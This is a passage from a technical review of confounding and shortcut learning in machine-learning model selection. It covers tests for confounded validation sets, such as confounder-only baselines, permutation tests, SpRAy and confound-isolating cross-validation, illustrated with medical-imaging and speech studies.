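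$$\rho<-\left(\frac{s}{R}+(1-s)R\right).$$

At $s=98\%$ the right-hand side is at most $-0.28$, which it reaches at $R=7$. Validation and test accuracy are therefore inversely correlated only if candidates that do better on one kind of example fairly consistently do worse on the other. If candidates that do better on aligned examples also tend to do better on conflicting ones, validation and test accuracy correlate positively, however strong the confounder.

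This accounts for much of the apparent disagreement. New CIFAR-10 images collected like the old ones should leave $t$ close to $s$, which makes the range for $k$ very narrow, and models ranging from nearest neighbours to modern networks differ greatly in general quality. Teney and colleagues held the network fixed and varied only the last layer, which removes most of the variation in quality and leaves the trade-off visible. They also suggest, informally, that inverse patterns become more likely as the shift grows. The formula gives a reason, because lowering $t$ widens the range for $k$. But like the overstatement formula, it covers only changes in proportions, and fog or a new scanner can change accuracy for reasons unrelated to a confounder.

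### Label errors and complete fitting

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) suggest that memorised label errors can make candidates gain accuracy on one kind of example while losing it on the other. They trained networks on their own version of Colored MNIST until the networks fitted every training label, then tested them on digits with correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Accuracy on the original and shifted data rose together when few training labels were wrong, but the correlation turned negative when many were.

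They repeated this on a dataset of satellite images in which geographic region is correlated with the label. They fine-tuned more than 400 networks that varied in type, width and training settings, and added label noise with a probability of 0.5, far more than most real datasets contain.

| Training labels | Fit to training labels | Original and shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added | Complete | Inversely correlated |
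| No noise added | Complete | Positively correlated |
| Noise added | Incomplete | Positively correlated, less strongly |

Early stopping, stronger regularisation or narrower networks caused the incomplete fitting. In these experiments, a confounder alone didn't produce the inverse correlation, and additional tests suggest that label noise alone didn't either.

Sanyal and colleagues explain the mechanism with a linear classifier. To fit a wrong label, the classifier has to put weight on nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the task. These weights do little harm on the original data, but a shift can push many nuisance features in a harmful direction at once. Suppose the classifier uses $n$ nuisance features with weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in size, the average shift runs against those weights with strength $\gamma$, and the random part of the shift has scale $\sigma$. Let $C$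 be the highest score the classifier gives to any example it assigns to the positive class, and suppose $C\le\tau\gamma n$, so that none of these examples is too far from the decision boundary. Then the shift turns a positive prediction into a negative one with probability at least

$$1-\exp\left(-\frac{n\,(\tau\gamma-C/n)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right).$$

The probability approaches 1 as $n$ grows. More training data can make this worse because, at a fixed rate of label errors, the model has more wrong labels to memorise and uses more nuisance features to do so. In simulations with a linear classifier, more data always raised original accuracy but lowered shifted accuracy when some labels were wrong.

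Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations on datasets to which nobody had added label noise, so the result doesn't mean that label errors are always required. Those datasets may contain natural errors, but a trade-off can also arise without any. Teney and colleagues prove that in linear regression, adding a feature that predicts the target less reliably after the shift always lowers the error on the original data, and raises it on the shifted data if the reliability changes enough.

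### Test data that leave the confounder in place

When models' validation accuracy and their accuracy on shifted data fall on a line, it may only mean that the benchmark never changed the confounder. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features, and shows that the line disappears under those conditions. Its forerunner, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, explains that the shifted data must reverse the misleading associations or make them much noisier. Salaudeen and colleagues audited the leading datasets for testing models on shifted data and found that most still showed a line. They call these datasets misspecified for measuring robustness to spurious correlations.

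Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the problem with X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of them show a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis, and a model had learned to look for the tube. As with the model that relied on patients' positioning, a test at a second hospital with the same routine wouldn't expose this reliance. The candidates' accuracies at the two hospitals could lie on a line just because some models detect tubes better than others.

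The lack of a linear relation between validation and test accuracy doesn't prove that a test exposes shortcuts. Random noise on CIFAR-10 images weakened the relation without any confounder. A positive relation doesn't prove that the confounder stayed in place either, since large differences in quality among the candidate models may produce it. On the larger CLEVR-Hans dataset, validation accuracy ranked four models almost correctly even though the confounders no longer held in the test images.

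Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for failures hidden inside test sets on which models' accuracy rises linearly with their accuracy on the original data. They recorded which test examples each of up to 4,200 models got right, then searched for a subset of a given size on which models with higher original accuracy did worse. They measured the correlation between original accuracy and subset accuracy on models they had kept out of the search.

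The largest effect was in chest X-rays, where 1,800 models classified images by whether they showed a medical finding. The correlation between original and shifted accuracy was 0.86 across the full shifted test set, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 images. The table lists the largest subset in each dataset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Shifted test examples | Largest subset with an inverse correlation | Share |
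|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour tissue, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects in four photo collections | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour tissue, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

In terms of the formula, such a search removes aligned examples and so lowers $t$ until $k$ falls inside the range.

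Anyone who searches for a negative correlation could find one, so Salaudeen and colleagues ran several checks. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the negative correlation. The negative correlation weakened but persisted when they used some families of networks to select the subsets and others to measure the correlation. The selected X-rays also differed from the full set in the patients' sex and race and in how often support devices appeared. Mislabelled test images may still explain part of the effect, because a better model matches wrong labels less often. The near-zero correlation for the most misclassified examples is evidence against this but doesn't rule it out.

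For vision-language models used without any training on the collected data, accuracy on the original data correlated positively with accuracy on the selected subsets, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because both sets may be equally new to the models, or both may have been in their training data.

### What a developer can check

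A developer who has recorded the confounder can measure each candidate's accuracy separately on aligned and conflicting validation examples, calculate $k$ for the leading candidates, and compare it with the range for the expected $t$. This requires enough conflicting examples. With only four among 200 images, each one changes the accuracy on conflicting examples by 25 points, so $k$ is mostly noise. A random fifth of the follicle images would contain about 54 conflicting ones, each changing that accuracy by about 2 points.

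A developer who has no record of the confounder needs labelled data from a source where there is reason to believe the confounder's association with the label is different. The plot of accuracy on the shifted data against validation accuracy should show each training run separately and include early checkpoints and candidates with mediocre validation scores. The developer should pay most attention to the slope among the best candidates.

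Training accuracy can also help show whether validation accuracy tracks accuracy after the confounder changes. If an audit suggests that 5% of the labels are wrong and a network still fits all of them, it has memorised the errors. Sanyal and colleagues saw the correlation between the two accuracies turn negative under this condition. A checkpoint that fits the training labels less completely is then worth considering, even if its validation accuracy is slightly lower.

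## Testing whether a validation set is confounded

A developer can test a validation set for confounding before using it to choose a model. The easiest test needs only a record of the suspected confounder, with no images or neural network.

### Predicting the label from the confounder alone

The developer trains a simple model with the suspected confounder as its only input, then scores it on held-out data in the same way as the real candidates. If this model does well, a shortcut model could do equally well on the validation data, provided that the shortcut model can detect the confounder in its input.

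Medical studies usually report such scores as an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A classifier gives every patient a score, and the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, the AUC doesn't depend on a threshold or on how common the disease is in the sample. If the only input is a confounder with two values, the AUC is the average of the accuracies in the two classes, which is 0.98 for the background of the bird photographs and about 0.82 for follicle size.

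*Machine learning enables detection of early-stage colorectal cancer by whole-genome sequencing* (Wan, Weinberg and colleagues, 2019) reports this test on 817 blood samples, 546 from patients with colorectal cancer and 271 from people without it. The samples came from institutions and commercial biobanks in the United States, Germany and Scotland. The main classifier used cell-free DNA, which consists of DNA fragments circulating in the blood, some of them from tumours. It reached an AUC of 0.92 in ordinary cross-validation. Wan and colleagues also trained a separate model on each of four suspected confounders. They scored each model twice, once with random splits and once with splits designed to make its confounder useless.

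| Only input | AUC with random splits | AUC with splits designed for the confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Laboratory batch | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Processing date | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Institution | 0.87 | 0.51 |

A classifier that used only the name of the institution, with no blood test, scored within 0.05 of the DNA classifier. At a threshold that correctly cleared 85% of the people without cancer, it found 74% of the cancers, while the DNA classifier found 85%.

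This doesn't mean that the DNA classifier used the institution. A classifier that responded only to tumour DNA might also reach 0.92, so the difference between 0.92 and 0.87 doesn't measure how much the biology contributed. The baseline shows that a high validation AUC is weak evidence of a sound model. On the splits designed for institution, the DNA classifier's AUC fell to 0.83, but those splits also cut its average number of training samples from 654 to 264. Wan and colleagues found that training on fewer samples in itself lowered the classifier's sensitivity, so the institution accounts for only part of the drop, and the size of that part is unknown. The 0.51 for institution alone is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.74.

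A high baseline can also reflect an association that will persist when the test is used. The median age was 71 among the patients and 60 among the controls, and older people get colorectal cancer more often. A high baseline from age indicates confounding only if age predicts cancer better in the collected samples than it would among the people who will take the test.

Low baselines for single variables don't rule out confounding. Two recorded variables may predict the label well only in combination, so it's worth training one more model on all the recorded variables at once.

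### Removing the part of the input that should matter

If nobody recorded the confounder, the developer can delete the part of each input that the label is supposed to depend on and see whether a model can still predict the label. With the bird photographs, this would mean painting over the birds.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, did the equivalent with sound. They started with the Pitt corpus, a widely used collection of recordings in which people with and without Alzheimer's disease describe a picture. They cut out all the speech, joined the remaining silences in each recording, and fine-tuned a speech network on the silence. They repeated this on a Mandarin dataset and on two competition datasets, ADReSS and ADReSSo, whose organisers had removed noise from Pitt recordings and evened out the volume.

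| Recordings | Accuracy on the original recording | Accuracy on silence only |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt corpus | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| Pitt corpus after noise reduction | 82.0% | 63.1% |
| ADReSS | 80.7% | 56.7% |
| ADReSSo | 77.7% | 61.3% |
| Mandarin dataset | 81.0% | 57.3% |

On the Pitt corpus, the network did slightly better without the patients' voices than with them. Liu and colleagues attribute this to background noise and other differences in the recording environment. They also trained a network only on the participants' speech and tested it only on the interviewers'. It still identified which interviews were with Alzheimer's patients 83.1% of the time, compared with 64.1% on the Mandarin recordings.

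Noise reduction lowered accuracy on the complete Pitt recordings to about the level of the other datasets. The same processing barely affected accuracy on the complete Mandarin recordings, which went from 81.0% to 80.7%, so damage to the speech probably doesn't explain the drop on Pitt.

The test depends on how completely the object is deleted. Painting over a bird leaves an outline, and if waterbirds have longer necks, the outline reveals the label. A high score could then come from the outline, which has to be ruled out before attributing the score to the background.

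### Predicting the confounder from the input

A confounder can mislead a model only if the model can detect it. The background of a photograph is easy to see, but it's less obvious that an X-ray reveals which hospital took it. To test whether a confounder is detectable, the developer trains a network to predict it instead of the label.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. Their neural network misclassified the source of only 12 of 22,062 NIH images and 2 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images.

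The hospital an image came from also helped predict the diagnosis. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Ranking the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia. Zech and colleagues then trained a network to detect pneumonia on images from both hospitals.

| Test images | AUC for pneumonia |
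|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The AUC for the pooled images is well above the AUC at either hospital because a network can rank most of the pooled pairs correctly just by recognising the hospitals. The AUC compares each image with pneumonia to each image without it. In about 73% of these pairs, judging by the numbers in the full dataset, the image with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH. Recognising the hospital doesn't help when both images come from the same one, so a developer who has recorded the confounder can expose the problem without outside data by calculating the AUC separately for each value of the confounder.

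A network can use a confounder as a shortcut only if it can predict the confounder from its input, but being able to predict it doesn't prove that the network uses it. A network trained to find pneumonia might not use the hospital, even though another network can identify it. But if a strong network can't predict the confounder at all, the developer can worry about it much less.

### Testing on data from another source

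One can also test the trained model on data in which the association is absent or different. The pneumonia network's AUC dropped from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana. This drop alone is weak evidence of confounding, because a model can do worse at a new hospital for other reasons. Networks trained at only one hospital couldn't gain anything from telling hospitals apart, yet their AUC also fell at a new one, from 0.802 to 0.717 for the network trained at Mount Sinai and tested at NIH, and from 0.750 to 0.695 for the one trained at NIH and tested at Mount Sinai. The Indiana AUC is also uncertain (0.745 to 0.885), since only 39 of the images showed pneumonia.

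Zech and colleagues therefore built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. Each had 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, with pneumonia in 5% overall. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network did about as well on data from Indiana as on held-out data from the two hospitals. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the AUC rose on held-out data from the two hospitals but not on data from Indiana. The total numbers of patients and cases were the same throughout, so this is much better evidence that the difference between the hospitals had inflated the validation score.

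An inflated score doesn't always lead to the wrong choice of model. The network trained on data from both hospitals had a higher AUC in Indiana than those trained only on data from Mount Sinai (0.756) or NIH (0.725), although the confidence intervals overlap. A developer who picked it for its inflated AUC of 0.931 would have greatly overestimated its quality but may still have picked the best of the three networks.

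*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar problem in diagnosing hip fractures, where the confounders are variables describing patients and their care.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of healthy people from another. The source then predicts the label perfectly, and a random split produces a validation set with no examples in which the two conflict. *Evaluation of deep learning for COVID‐19 diagnosis* (2021) tested networks on healthy X-rays from a different collection than the one used in training. The VGG19 network still recognised 96% of the COVID-19 cases but correctly identified at most 1% of the healthy people, so its overall accuracy was 48%. It had probably learned what the first collection of healthy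 X-rays looked like and classified everything else as COVID-19. When the task was to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia, accuracy after the swap was 53% or 73%, depending on which collection the network had trained on.

Switching to data from another source changes the scanners, the patients and the file processing all at once. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) uses data from other hospitals in Britain and Spain, but also runs a more specific test by redefining the classes within a single hospital, for example by counting patients with other kinds of pneumonia as positive. If a supposed COVID-19 detector does as well or better on that task, it probably responds to pneumonia in general. A difference between hospitals can't explain the result because the hospital stays the same.

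### Shuffling labels within each level of the confounder

The tests so far leave it to the developer to judge how much of a score comes from the confounder. Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding*, estimates this by shuffling labels. In the bird example, the procedure would be:

1. Sort the photographs by background.
2. Shuffle the labels among the photographs with land, and separately among those with water. Do this in the training data and in the test data.
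3. Train a model on the shuffled training labels and score it on the shuffled test labels.
4. Repeat many times with new shuffles.

The shuffling breaks the link between a bird and its label but keeps the link between background and label, because each background keeps its original numbers of landbird and waterbird labels. The scores in step 3 are meant to show what the training algorithm can achieve from the background alone.

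These scores allow two tests. If the original model's score is higher than almost all of them, the algorithm has learned something about the label beyond the confounder. If their average is clearly above chance, the algorithm has learned the confounder. In one of Chaibub Neto's simulations, the shuffled AUCs were around 0.9 and the original was 0.98, so the classifier had learned both. In another, the original AUC of about 0.75 was in the middle of the shuffled AUCs (p = 0.59), so the classifier had learned only the confounder.

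He also proposes a corrected AUC. Let $m$ and $\sigma_r$ be the mean and standard deviation of the AUCs after shuffling within levels, and $\sigma_0$ the standard deviation after shuffling all labels freely. Then

$$\text{corrected AUC}=0.5+(\text{AUC}-m)\,\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_r},\qquad \sigma_0\approx\sqrt{\frac{n_++n_-+1}{12\,n_+n_-}},$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative test examples. The correction finds the AUC that would be as surprising under free shuffling as the observed AUC is under restricted shuffling. It relies on both sets of AUCs being roughly normally distributed, which he found reasonable for test sets of 30 or 100 examples but not for 15. Nothing guarantees that the result equals the AUC one would measure on unconfounded data.

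The test for whether a model has learned the confounder becomes more sensitive with every additional shuffle, so a developer could make a trivial effect significant by running more shuffles. Chaibub Neto limits the number of shuffles to the size of the test set. Even so, with 100 test examples per class and 200 shuffles, an average AUC of 0.51 is about 3.5 standard errors above chance, so the size of the average is more informative than its p-value.

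*Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems* (Ferrari, Retico and Bacciu, 2019) points out a more basic problem. Shuffling within levels doesn't remove the label's own signal when the confounder and label are strongly associated. Of the 400 training photographs with land, 392 show landbirds, so shuffling their labels leaves an average of 96% unchanged. A network that uses only the bird can therefore still learn from the shuffled labels and score far above chance, and the test then wrongly indicates that it learned the background.

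Ferrari and colleagues confirmed this with simulated data in which the suspected confounder had no effect on the inputs. The average AUC after shuffling rose steadily as that variable became more strongly associated with the label, and the test eventually gave false positives. In Chaibub Neto's simulations, the test had given false positives at the expected rate. But those simulations didn't cover this case, because whenever the confounder had no effect on the inputs, it was also unassociated with the label.

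The objection affects the test of whether a model has learned the confounder, and therefore also the use of the average score to measure confounding. This matters in practice because researchers use restricted shuffling to decide which variables to correct for. *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think* (Sinha and Raamana, 2025) recommends doing so instead of correcting for every recorded variable. If Ferrari and colleagues are right, a harmless variable that is strongly associated with the label could appear to be among those most in need of correction.

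### The Confounding Index

Ferrari and colleagues propose an alternative that doesn't depend on how strong the association is in the collected data. They create the association themselves by choosing training sets in which a share $(1+b)/2$ of the examples is aligned, with $b$ ranging from 0 to 1. At $b=0$ the confounder is independent of the label, and at $b=1$ there are no conflicting examples. The proportions in the bird photographs correspond to $b=0.96$, and those in the follicle images to about 0.64.

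For each $b$, they train a classifier and measure its AUC once on aligned examples only and once on conflicting examples only. The area between the two curves is

$$\Phi=\int_0^1\left[\text{AUC}_{\text{aligned}}(b)-\text{AUC}_{\text{conflicting}}(b)\right]db.$$

They repeat this with the association reversed, so that waterbirds mostly appear on land, and take the larger of the two values as the Confounding Index. It is 0 if the confounder makes no difference, and approaches 1 if even a slight association in the training data completely misleads the classifier. The index is defined only if, in at least one direction of the association, the AUC rises with $b$ on aligned examples and falls on conflicting examples. When neither direction meets this condition, some other variable is usually interfering.

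They applied it to brain scans of people with and without autism, collected at 40 sites. The classifier was a logistic regression on 296 measurements of brain structure.

| Suspected confounder | Confounding Index | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|
| Handedness | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Sex | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Site | 0.54 | 0.02 |

The index for age was above 0.6 when the two age groups were 11 years apart. Ferrari and colleagues conclude that studies which admitted only right-handed people had probably discarded participants needlessly, while the many studies that ignored site had neglected an important confounder. The same kind of classifier could tell two sites apart with an AUC of 0.99, yet the index for site was only 0.54, which shows that being able to detect a confounder is different from being misled by it.

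The index measures how vulnerable a type of classifier is to a confounder. It doesn't test whether a given validation set is confounded, or whether a given model uses the confounder. Computing it also takes a lot of data, because the training set at $b=0$ has equal numbers from all four groups and every other relevant variable has to be matched. When the confounder was sex, matching reduced a collection of 2,226 people to about 150. The bird collection has far too few photographs in the conflicting groups, with only 10 in each across the training and validation data combined.

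### The partial confounder test

For model selection, the most convenient of these tests is one that takes a finished model and needs no retraining. Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, uses only three columns of data: the true labels $y$, the model's predictions $\hat y$ and the confounder $c$. A simple correlation between predictions and confounder wouldn't be enough. A perfect bird classifier's predictions correlate with the background too, because the true labels do. The partial confounder test therefore examines whether predictions and confounder are still related among examples with the same true label. Its null hypothesis is

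$$\hat y \perp c \mid y,$$

meaning that once the label is known, the confounder says nothing more about the prediction.

The test first estimates how the confounder is distributed for each value of the label. It then creates shuffled copies of the confounder that keep this distribution, and calculates the $R^2$ of the predictions with the real confounder and with each copy. The p-value is the share of copies whose $R^2$ is at least as high as the real confounder's. For example, if the classes are landbirds and waterbirds and the confounder is one of two backgrounds, this amounts to shuffling the backgrounds within each class.

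This works well even on small validation sets, where four conflicting images can be enough to establish that a strong shortcut exists. Suppose a model predicts purely from the background, and the validation set contains the usual 200 photographs, with two conflicting ones in each class. There are 4,950 ways to choose two of the 100 photographs in each class, so only about one in 24.5 million (4,950²) shuffles reproduces the match between predictions and backgrounds. The predictions of Delzer and Bender's coloured-squares model matched the backgrounds on all but one validation image, and a match at least that good would occur by chance about once in 8 million shuffles.

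The number of shuffles sets the lowest p-value a permutation test can give. *Radiomics side experiments and DAFIT approach in identifying pulmonary hypertension* (Priya, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2021) tested whether heart-scan models predicted the disease better than age, body size and hypertension did. It reports p = 0.0099 for every combination of model and confounder. This is the lowest value 100 shuffles can give, so these p-values can't be used to rank the models.

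Spisak also describes a full confounder test, which examines whether predictions and labels are still related once the confounder is known. The two tests are easy to confuse because a small p-value is a good sign in this test but a bad sign in the other.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Meaning of a small p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Partial confounder test | Given the label, predictions don't depend on the confounder | The predictions contain confounder information that the label doesn't explain |
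| Full confounder test | Given the confounder, predictions don't depend on the label | The confounder alone doesn't explain the predictions |

A model can fail the partial test and pass the full one, and many real models probably do, since they use both the confounder and other information. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* (2026) applied both tests, with 1,000 permutations each, to models that predict sleep health from brain scans, because such scans also reveal a person's age and sex.

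No test of this kind works without assumptions. Spisak cites a theorem by Shah and Peters that a conditional independence test has no useful power to detect dependence if it stays within its stated false-alarm rate for all possible data. His test needs a good estimate of how the confounder depends on the label, but it assumes nothing about how the predictions are distributed, so it suits neural networks, whose outputs are often far from normally distributed. On brain-connectivity data from 1,865 people, it revealed previously unreported confounders and several cases where standard methods had failed to remove confounding.

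A small p-value in the partial test doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut. Large growing follicles tend to be further developed than small ones and have more layers of cells. A model that only counted layers would be more confident about the large ones, so its predictions would vary with size even among follicles with the same label. A large p-value may only mean that there were too few conflicting examples.

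### Finding confounders that nobody suspected

All of these tests need either a suspected confounder or data from elsewhere. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) proposes spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) for finding confounders that no one has thought of. SpRAy starts from attribution maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. The paper computes these maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the model's output backwards through its layers and divides it among the pixels, so that the pixels' scores add up to the output.

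A person can inspect a few dozen such maps but not thousands, so SpRAy computes the maps for all images of a class and groups similar ones by spectral clustering, a method that uses the eigenvalues of a similarity matrix. Large gaps between successive eigenvalues suggest that the maps fall into distinct clusters. A person then inspects examples from each cluster and judges whether the model's strategy for those images is legitimate.

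They applied this to PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, and to a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of image classifier. The classifier's maps for horses fell into four clusters. In one, the classifier responded to the horse and rider, and in another to hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones, it responded to a source tag, a line of text in the corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and apparently no one had noticed that it was characteristic of those photographs.

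Lapuschkin and colleagues then checked the finding by editing images. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs greatly weakened the classifier's prediction but hardly changed a deep network's, although both models had excellent test accuracy on horses. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from car to horse.

The confounder-only baseline would have made this tag look fairly harmless. If a fifth of the horse photographs carry the tag and no other photographs do, the tag alone has an AUC of just 0.6, but the classifier can still depend on it almost entirely in the photographs where it appears.

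The deep network had also learned to use a shortcut, the padding at the edges of aeroplane photographs. The developers had added padding to make photographs square, and for aeroplanes it was mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected attribution maps for all 20 classes by eye, and found it only when SpRAy showed clearly separated clusters for aeroplanes. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output.

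SpRAy is best at finding confounders that occupy their own part of the image. An attribution map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not which features of those parts the model used. If a model uses the size of a follicle, its map may highlight the same cells as the map of a model that uses the number of cell layers. A pink tint from one hospital's staining covers the whole image, so it has no region of its own to highlight. Differences between hospitals in the pneumonia study were similarly hard to localise, because many regions of an X-ray helped identify the hospital.

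Clustering can reveal a shortcut only if the model's use of it varies between images. If every horse photograph had the same tag in the same place and the model always used it, the maps would all look alike and wouldn't form a separate cluster. A shortcut that affects only a few images may also be too rare to form one. The method examines one model at a time, so finding no shortcut in one candidate doesn't rule out that others use one in the same validation set. When a cluster looks suspicious, the developer should edit the feature in and out of some images, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tag, before concluding that the model relies on it.

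## Building or reweighting a validation set so that the confounder carries no information

A developer who has recorded the confounder can drop or reweight validation examples until the confounder no longer predicts the label. The developer can also remove the confounder's effect from the inputs or, if the data come from several sources, hold out a whole source.

### Why ordinary cross-validation can't judge a correction

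Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda (2017), in *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds*, explain why cross-validation can't show whether a training method has made a model rely less on a confounder. The confounder and the label are associated in the same way in the held-out folds as in the training folds, so using the confounder still raises a model's accuracy. In the invented bird example, a method that turned the shortcut model into the sound one would lower cross-validated accuracy from 98.1% to 92.0%, and the developer would conclude that the method had made the model worse. Rao and colleagues therefore require a test set in which the confounder and the label are related as they are in the population where the model will be used.

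They built such test sets from two collections of brain scans. In the first, the task was to predict people's scores on a dementia questionnaire, and the confounder was sex. They selected 400 people among whom sex and score were unrelated, and split them in half. They drew training sets of 100 people, in which men tended to have higher scores, from one half and tested the resulting models on the other. In the second collection, the task was to predict age, and the confounder was the hospital that made the scan. The table gives the mean squared errors after training on the confounded samples.

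| Training method | Dementia score | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the confounder | 8.02 | 30.08 |
| Subtract its estimated effect from the images | 7.94 | 31.66 |
| Add it as an input | 8.43 | 31.54 |
| Weight the training examples | 8.02 | 29.91 |

No correction clearly beat the baseline on both tasks, and adding the confounder as an input made predictions worse on both. Every method did better when Rao and colleagues trained it on samples without the association, so the confounding had made predictions worse and the corrections mostly failed to fix this. A developer shouldn't assume that a correction has worked.

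### Matching

When a confounder has two values, the simplest way to balance a validation set is to discard examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. The 200 bird photographs include only two landbirds on water and two waterbirds on land, so a balanced set would have two photographs per group, or eight in total.

A continuous confounder such as age has no groups to equalise. Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022), in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, propose confound-isolating cross-validation for this case. It starts with the whole collection as the candidate test set and shrinks it:

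1. Estimate how common each combination of label $y$ and confounder $z$ is, $p(y,z)$, and how common it would be if the two were independent, $p(y)\,p(z)$.
2. Draw four people at random and remove them from the candidate test set. The probability of drawing a person is proportional to $p(y,z)/[p(y)\,p(z)]$, so people with over-represented combinations are more likely to go.
3. Repeat until a fifth of the collection is left. This is the test set, and everyone removed goes into the training set.
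4. Train a model on the training set and score it on the test set.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with new random draws and average the scores.

Chyzhyk and colleagues tried this on brain scans from CamCAN, a Cambridge study of people aged 18 to 88, and from the UK Biobank, a large health study. One task was to predict fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which declines with age. The correlation between intelligence score and age was −0.67 among all 608 participants. Removing half of them weakened it to −0.17, and it was close to zero in the final test set.

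The next table compares ordinary cross-validation with the confound-isolating version. The number in brackets is the error after shuffling the labels, which estimates chance-level error.

| Task | Confounder | Mean absolute error, ordinary | Mean absolute error, confound-isolating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (CamCAN) | Head motion | 6.17 (16.00) | 6.49 (15.21) |
| Age (UK Biobank) | Head motion | 4.82 (6.95) | 5.08 (7.26) |
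| Fluid intelligence (CamCAN) | Age | 4.10 (6.05) | 4.31 (4.60) |
| Income, from questionnaires (UK Biobank) | Education | 0.79 (0.93) | 0.85 (0.94) |

Head motion was a plausible confounder because children and older people move more in the scanner than young adults. But the age models kept most of their advantage over chance when motion carried no information about age. The intelligence model's advantage fell from 1.95 points to 0.29 (p = 0.06). Its error rose by only 0.21 points, so a developer who looked only at the error would have missed this loss. The two procedures test on different people, so their errors are comparable only relative to chance. The income result is hard to interpret because the errors varied a lot between test sets.

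Moving the rare combinations into the test set leaves fewer for training, which makes the training data more confounded. If a developer set aside 75 follicle images from each group, the share of aligned examples among the remaining 1,207 would rise from 82% to 90%. A model trained on those images could do worse than one trained on the original mix, and its score would then underestimate how well the training method works.

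If the label and confounder are very strongly associated, there may be only one possible balanced test set, and repeating the sampling would then add nothing. Chyzhyk and colleagues recommend checking how much the test sets overlap. Random test sets that each contain a fifth of the data would share 20% of their members on average, and their test sets shared 27% to 36%. The 1,000 bird photographs in the training and validation data include only 20 conflicting ones, so the largest balanced set has 40 photographs. A set of that size would use the same 20 conflicting photographs in every repetition and leave none for training.

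### Reweighting

Instead of discarding examples, the developer can keep them all and count some more than others. The weight for an example with label $y$ and confounder value $z$ is

$$w(y,z)=\frac{p(y)\,p(z)}{p(y,z)},$$

and the weighted accuracy is the total weight of the correctly classified examples divided by the total weight of all examples. Rao and colleagues derive an equivalent formula, which they use to weight training examples. Like the overstatement formula, it assumes that only the proportions of the groups differ between collection and use, not the images within them.

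In the bird photographs, the two classes are equally common, and so are the two backgrounds, so each group would make up 25% of the set if background and label were independent. The groups actually make up 49%, 1%, 1% and 49%, so an aligned photograph gets a weight of $0.25/0.49\approx0.51$ and a conflicting one gets $0.25/0.01=25$. The 196 aligned photographs then have a total weight of 100, and so do the four conflicting ones. Because the classes and backgrounds are equally common here, the weighted accuracy equals the average group accuracy (AGA), the plain mean of the four group accuracies.

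The price is precision. Statisticians measure it with the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise estimate:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{200^2}{196\times0.51^2+4\times25^2}\approx\frac{40{,}000}{2{,}551}\approx16.$$

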